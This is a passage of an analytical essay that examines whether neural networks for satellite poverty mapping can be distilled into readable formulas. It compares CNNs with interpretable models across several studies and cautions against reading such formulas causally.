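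SymTorch can also produce explanations of this kind. Tan and colleagues used it to fit formulas to a model's behaviour around a single case. On eight tabular datasets, these formulas matched the model more closely on average than the straight-line approximations of LIME, a widely used explanation tool. They also fitted formulas to a small Llama model's answers to arithmetic questions. For addition, multiplication and temperature conversion, the candidates included the correct formula, but the selection rule picked a more complicated one. They take this as a sign that the model mostly gets these tasks right but makes some systematic errors.

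Replacing the network with the formula often reduces accuracy. *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (2026) applies the method to GNNs in chemistry and materials science, where the original networks generally had the lowest errors. In finance, *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) reports that formulas distilled from a trading network were not uniformly better when used in its place.

Alford and colleagues describe the trade-off in the most detail. They trained a network on 113,543 simulations of three-planet systems to predict how long each would remain stable, then distilled it into a formula. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the prediction is off by about a factor of ten. For systems like those in the training data, the network's error was 1.12 and the formula's was 1.34, while guessing the same time for every system gave 1.66. On a different set of systems,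 laid out on a regular grid, the formula's error was lower than the network's, at 1.52 compared with 1.74. But the formula was worse at the simpler task of telling stable systems from unstable ones on that grid, getting 60% right compared with the network's 73%.

The network's contribution is also uncertain. A direct search on the simulation data, without a network, found a formula with an error of 1.22 on the familiar systems, lower than the distilled formula's. But the direct search was allowed a more complex formula, and Alford and colleagues report that it did not extend as well to systems with five planets.

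Their work does support one of Vinuesa and Sirmacek's hopes, that a readable model would show specialists where it needs improvement. The formula overestimated the width of one band of unstable systems, and the researchers traced the error to a single variable, which measures how much the planets' orbits vary in size.

Other researchers, instead of distilling a conventional network, train one that is easier to write as a formula. In *KAN-SR*, Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez (2025) use a network made of adjustable curves, each depending on one variable, and match every curve to a familiar function such as a logarithm. Gao, Yi and Sun (2026) argue in *MorphingNet* that such matching loses accuracy, and propose a network that is an exact formula throughout training. One of their trained networks had 519 constants before a further procedure reduced it to a short expression, so a model that is a formula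 is not necessarily readable. Both approaches fit Vinuesa and Sirmacek's ideal of a model that is interpretable from the start, but neither helps with a network that already exists.

### Has it worked on images?

Tan and colleagues did not test any image models. Mall, Phoo and colleagues write in *DiSciPLE* (2025) that symbolic regression fails on images because images contain too many inputs. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has nearly 200,000 numbers, and no pixel has a stable meaning, since a roof, for example, can appear anywhere in the picture.

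*SatelliteFormula* (Yu, Idris and colleagues, 2025) produces formulas from satellite images, but a large neural network still processes the image first. Many of its targets are vegetation indices, which scientists already calculate from the image's colour bands with simple formulas, and its training rewards expressions that resemble known ones. Its success is therefore weak evidence that it could find formulas for quantities that have no known one, such as household consumption.

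Mall and colleagues search for short computer programs instead of algebraic formulas. A language model writes and revises the programs, which can use a separate neural network to find objects such as buildings or roads in a satellite image. For population density, the programs' error was 35% lower than that of the closest non-interpretable model they tested. A planner can read how a program combines the objects, but the network that finds them is still a black box.

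## Would the method work for mapping poverty from satellite images?

Vinuesa and Sirmacek's main example is the 2016 poverty study, but their description of its network does not match the original paper. Whether a formula could replace the network depends on what the network computes.

### How the 2016 model works

Governments usually measure poverty with household surveys, which are slow and expensive. Between 2000 and 2010, fourteen African countries carried out no survey that could give a national poverty figure. Jean, Burke and colleagues, in *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty* (2016), set out to fill such gaps with a CNN. They had too few examples to train one directly, because a CNN usually needs a very large number of labelled images and a single survey covers only hundreds of places.

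They worked around this by using night lights. Richer places tend to be brighter at night, and satellites record the brightness of the whole globe. Xie, Jean and colleagues (2016) had presented the idea a few months earlier in *Transfer Learning from Deep Features for Remote Sensing and Poverty Mapping*.

Jean and colleagues began with a CNN already trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, so it could pick out edges and corners. They trained it further to predict, from a daytime satellite image, how bright the same place is at night. The network learned to reduce each image to a list of numbers, called features, that help to predict brightness. Finally, they used ridge regression to predict survey results from these features. A ridge regression is a weighted sum with a penalty that keeps the weights small, which makes it less likely to fit chance patterns in a small survey.

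The survey results were averages for places about the size of a village or an urban ward. On places held back from training, the model explained 37% to 55% of the variation in household consumption across Nigeria, Tanzania, Uganda and Malawi. It explained 55% to 75% of the variation in wealth, measured by an index of what households own, across those four countries and Rwanda. It also predicted better than night lights used directly, though among places below the poverty line of $1.90 a day it explained only about 4 percentage points more of the variation in consumption.

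### What the 2021 account changed

According to Vinuesa and Sirmacek, the 2016 study identified features such as night-light intensity, roofing material and distance to urban areas, and used them to predict consumption. These variables have other roles in the 2016 paper itself.

| Variable | Role in the 2016 paper |
|---|---|
| Night-light intensity | The CNN's target in training; the final estimate does not use it |
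| Roofing material, distance to urban areas | Quantities that rise or fall with consumption in the survey data, which the researchers cite to explain why daytime images might help |
| Urban areas, nonurban areas, water, roads | Patterns that the researchers recognised in the network's filters after training |

Jean and colleagues suggest that training on night lights can help a CNN detect features such as roofing. Vinuesa and Sirmacek presented this reasonable guess as a list of features the network had detected.

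Vinuesa and Sirmacek also write that the predictions of consumption agree very well with the reported values, and then that the features account for "around 75%" of local economic results. But the 75% is the model's best result for wealth, in Rwanda, and its best result for consumption was 55%.

Vinuesa and Sirmacek offer the formula in their diagram only as an illustration. It uses night lights, roofing and distance, with symbols in place of numerical constants. In a later book chapter, *The potential of artificial intelligence for achieving healthy and sustainable societies*, Sirmacek, Gupta and colleagues (2022), including Vinuesa, write that the 2021 piece "showed" that interpretability would help people understand each parameter's influence, although it had only argued this.

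### From pixels to named variables

The last stage of the 2016 model is already a formula:

consumption = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + …

Here the b's are weights and the f's are the features the CNN extracts from an image. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but nobody knows exactly what f₁ measures. Looking at the filters helps only a little, because a filter that responds to roads does not measure the length of road in kilometres. Symbolic distillation could shorten this sum, but we still wouldn't know exactly what its variables measure. Applying the method to the earlier stages would mean searching for formulas over pixels, and symbolic regression fails at that.

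Someone has to measure the three variables before obtaining a formula like the one in the diagram. Night lights come directly from satellite data and distances from a map, but people or another network must identify the roofing.

*Generating Interpretable Poverty Maps using Object Detection in Satellite Images*, by Ayush and colleagues (2020), takes this kind of approach. In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) describe the earlier paper's inputs as counts of objects in very detailed commercial images. They group these counts with other features that are easier to interpret because researchers define them in advance. As in Mall and colleagues' programs, a black box still finds the objects, but a person can catch its mistakes more easily, by counting the trucks in the same image.

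Measuring the variables first also removes most of the reason for distillation. Cranmer and colleagues needed a network because their original problem was too large to search for a formula directly. With three named variables and a survey, an analyst can run symbolic regression, or even an ordinary regression, without training a CNN. A poverty CNN is worth distilling if it has found features in the images that the named variables miss, but nobody has named those features yet.

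### How much accuracy would a readable model lose?

In *Human bias and CNNs' superior insights in satellite based poverty mapping*, Sarmadi, Wahab and colleagues (2024) compared people, models built on named features, and a CNN on the same task. They used 608 sites in Tanzania, sorted into five wealth levels from survey data. They asked 102 experts, half of them with more than ten years of fieldwork in sub-Saharan Africa, to judge each site's level from satellite images. They also had every image scored by hand for features such as roofing, building density and road surface, and trained two standard models on the scores.

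| Method | Share exactly right | Share within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Experts | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression on named features | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Random forest on named features | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| CNN | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The logistic regression is the easiest model to interpret, since it turns weighted sums of the scores into probabilities. The random forest combines 100 decision trees, so a person can follow each tree but would struggle to follow them all together. The experts did poorly partly because they avoided the extremes and placed too many sites near the middle.

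The CNN led the logistic regression by 15 percentage points, but the two models did not have the same information, so making a model readable may reduce performance by less than that. The CNN's images were much coarser, with pixels 10 metres across instead of 0.6, but they covered far more of the surrounding land. Some of the CNN's advantage may come from the landscape around a village, which a readable model could also use if someone described it in named variables.

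The two models that used named features did worst at separating the poorest sites from all the others, which is the task an aid agency would most need them for. Both were little better than guessing. The CNN was better but still weak, scoring 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Readable inputs did better in a study that used map data instead of images. Browne, Matteson and colleagues (2021), in *Multivariate random forest prediction of poverty and malnutrition prevalence*, used random forests to predict the share of poor households in places across 11 countries in Africa, Asia and Central America. Their inputs included location, travel time to a city, tree cover, weather, food prices and armed conflict. With all countries pooled, the forests explained 58% of the variation. Browne and colleagues cite 59% for Jean and colleagues and 67% for a later CNN by Yeh, Perez and colleagues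 (2020), in *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being*.

The pooled figures are broadly comparable, as Browne and colleagues say, but some of the pooled variation comes from differences between countries, which an agency working in one country does not need to predict. Within countries, the average for Browne and colleagues fell to 49%, compared with 70% for Yeh and colleagues. Within single surveys, the Browne average fell to 44%. The studies also cover different countries and define poverty differently, so the comparison is rough.

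The result gives some support to Rudin's claim that readable models need not be less accurate on structured data. But each forest contained 2,000 trees, which makes it hard to read. Browne and colleagues call their forests interpretable, but they report a score for how much each kind of input improved the fit, which is closer to the explanations that Vinuesa and Sirmacek reject.

None of this directly tests symbolic distillation. To do that, researchers would have to distil a trained poverty CNN into a formula and compare the two on villages not used to build either. Sarmadi and colleagues, Browne and colleagues, and Ayush and colleagues built separate models from other inputs. Their work is evidence about whether named variables contain enough information to predict poverty, but not about whether a formula can keep what a CNN has learned.

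The best-performing maps have come from larger networks. Zheng and colleagues trained a model, Tempov, on three million pairs of satellite images, each showing one place in two seasons, so that it would learn to ignore seasonal change. They then adjusted it with survey data from 34 African countries, and it explained 63% of the variation in wealth across the continent. To show what it had learned, they coloured images by its main internal features and pointed out towns, roads and farmland. Jean and colleagues had done much the same with their filters ten years earlier. Neither approach produces a list of named variables with weights.

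### Predicting poverty and reducing it

Suppose that researchers overcome all this and hand an aid agency a short, accurate formula. In this invented example,

y = 1.50 + 1.00r + 0.10n − 0.02d

where y is predicted daily consumption per person in dollars, r is the share of houses with metal roofs, n is brightness at night and d is the distance to the nearest town in kilometres. For a village with r = 0.2, n = 1 and d = 30, the formula predicts $1.20.

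The agency notices the large weight on roofs and pays for metal roofs on every house, so r rises to 1. The effect on consumption depends on why metal roofs and consumption are correlated.

| | Before | After the new roofs |
|---|---|---|
| Formula's prediction | $1.20 | $2.00 |
| Actual consumption, if people buy metal roofs only once they are richer | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Actual consumption, if a dry house also saves $0.15 a day in spoiled grain | $1.20 | $1.35 |

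The formula is equally accurate before the programme in both cases, so the agency cannot use it to tell which case it faces. After the programme, the map wrongly puts the village above the $1.90 poverty line in both cases, and the village may lose aid it still needs. The other terms are also poor guides to what the agency should do. Street lamps would raise n without necessarily making anyone richer, while a good road to town might help a great deal and leave d unchanged.

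If the agency measures wealth by an index of possessions, the problem can be harder to notice. Such an index may include the type of roof, in which case a free roof raises the family's measured wealth by definition.

*Satellite Image and Machine Learning based Knowledge Extraction* (Hall, Ohlsson and Rögnvaldsson, 2022) describes a study of two Tanzanian villages in which Östberg and colleagues used signs such as tin roofs to rank wealth, then interviewed people about how they made a living. Sarmadi and colleagues report that much of the villages' gain came from growing sunflowers for sale, and that families invested some of it in better housing. The roofs were a good sign of who had become richer, but the researchers needed the interviews to learn why.

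A formula shows how each variable influences the prediction, but the better policies that Vinuesa and Sirmacek hope for depend on how each variable influences poverty itself. To learn that, an agency needs something like a trial in which randomly chosen villages receive roofs. The 2022 chapter goes further in reading the formula causally, and suggests that it may help people see which factors "should be supported or suppressed" to improve a region's situation.

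Other researchers are more cautious about inferring causes. Browne and colleagues found that their random forests mostly predicted each place's poverty by averaging the poverty of nearby places, and they call such relationships "clearly non-causal". Zheng and colleagues found that local temperature trends and nearby conflict were associated with changes in wealth, but they warn against assuming that these links are causal.

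Even a variable's influence on the prediction can be hard to determine when variables overlap. Sarmadi and colleagues removed features from their logistic regression one at a time to see which mattered most. Building density and greenery consistently ranked highest, but the third most important feature varied between roofing material, roof condition and the presence of vehicles. The ranking also changed with the type of logistic regression. Accuracy rose as they removed features, until only three were left. Several short formulas might therefore predict about equally well but give roofs quite different weights.

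Hall and colleagues offer a better model for what Vinuesa and Sirmacek want. Economists often describe production with a formula whose variables come from theory. For crops, these might be temperature, rainfall, sunlight and soil fertility, with a separate term for losses from causes such as poor access to markets. An analyst can use such a formula to ask what would happen if rainfall changed, because there are independent reasons to think that rain affects crops. A genetic search doesn't provide such reasons, because it picks variables for how well they fit the data.

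The case for a readable formula is stronger when the aim is to improve the map. In southern Nigeria, gas flares at oil sites shine brightly at night, although the places around them are not especially wealthy. Anyone who saw that the formula gave night lights a positive weight could predict that it would overestimate wealth in those places, and correct it. Yeh and colleagues spotted the same problem without a formula, by comparing maps made from night lights, from daytime images and from both, and found that their combined model had learned to ignore the flares.

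### Has opacity kept the maps out of use?

Yeh and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the information from their CNN is less interpretable than simpler measures, "perhaps inhibiting adoption by the policy community". They offer no evidence for this, and the "perhaps" suggests they knew it was a guess. Hall and colleagues reviewed 30 papers and found few practical uses of such maps. They argue that better explanations are essential for wider acceptance, but they attribute the slow uptake to several probable causes. They also note that researchers had concentrated on accuracy and largely set aside what users of the maps need.

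Nigeria's government adopted such a map before either the review or the 2021 piece appeared. In *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*, Smythe and Blumenstock (2022) describe how the government used maps made with machine learning to decide where to expand cash payments during the COVID-19 pandemic. The payments began in January 2021. Smythe and Blumenstock write in their abstract that millions of people benefited, but in describing the programme they give an eventual total of 1 million recipients.

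To make the maps, a CNN extracted features from satellite images, and a second model combined them with data on mobile-phone connectivity and other geographic information to estimate wealth in squares 2.4 kilometres across. The second model used gradient-boosted decision trees, a long series in which each tree corrects the errors left by those before it, so the combined model was not a readable formula.

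The government had practical reasons to accept this. It had no full register of poor households, and it could not send people from door to door in a pandemic. A large household survey in 2018, which supplied training data for the map, had covered only 13.8% of the country's wards, the smallest administrative areas.

Smythe and Blumenstock could evaluate the maps without knowing how the model reached its estimates, because they checked the results against a separate survey of 22,110 households. They simulated a programme big enough for a tenth of Nigeria's poor. When wards were chosen with the machine-learned map, 92% of the payments went to poor people, compared with 79% when they were chosen with the 2018 survey, with missing wards filled in. They also checked whether particular groups lost out, and found that households headed by women received less than their share under every method,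 including the survey.

Nigeria's case shows that a government can approve an opaque model for a decision this important, which is the opposite of what Vinuesa and Sirmacek concluded from Streams. But one government in an emergency is not much to generalise from, and Blumenstock had helped to build the maps. Other governments may well have turned such maps down because they could not understand them.

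More recent work suggests that uncertainty is an obstacle to using the maps. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) built a model that explains 75% of the variation in wealth across 38 African countries, about as well as any comparable model. They also calculated a range for each neighbourhood that should contain the true value 90% of the time. On a wealth index from 0 to 100, the typical range was 28.7 points wide. For a neighbourhood of average wealth, a range that wide runs from households with basic floors and few durable goods to households with televisions and refrigerators.

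They propose combining the map with surveys. An agency gives aid without a survey where the model predicts with high confidence that a neighbourhood is poor, withholds it where the model predicts with high confidence that it is not, and surveys the rest. The agency also sets a limit on the share of poor neighbourhoods it may wrongly exclude. In simulations for 17 countries, this delivered more aid per eligible recipient than surveying everywhere or paying everyone. The limit holds on average, not for every group, and it depends on a recent survey that represents the places where the agency works.

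Pettersson and colleagues note that the procedure works with many kinds of predictive model, so an agency could use it with a formula or a CNN. Making the model readable would not narrow the ranges, because their width depends on the size of the model's errors. A simpler but less accurate formula would widen the ranges and leave the agency with more neighbourhoods to survey.
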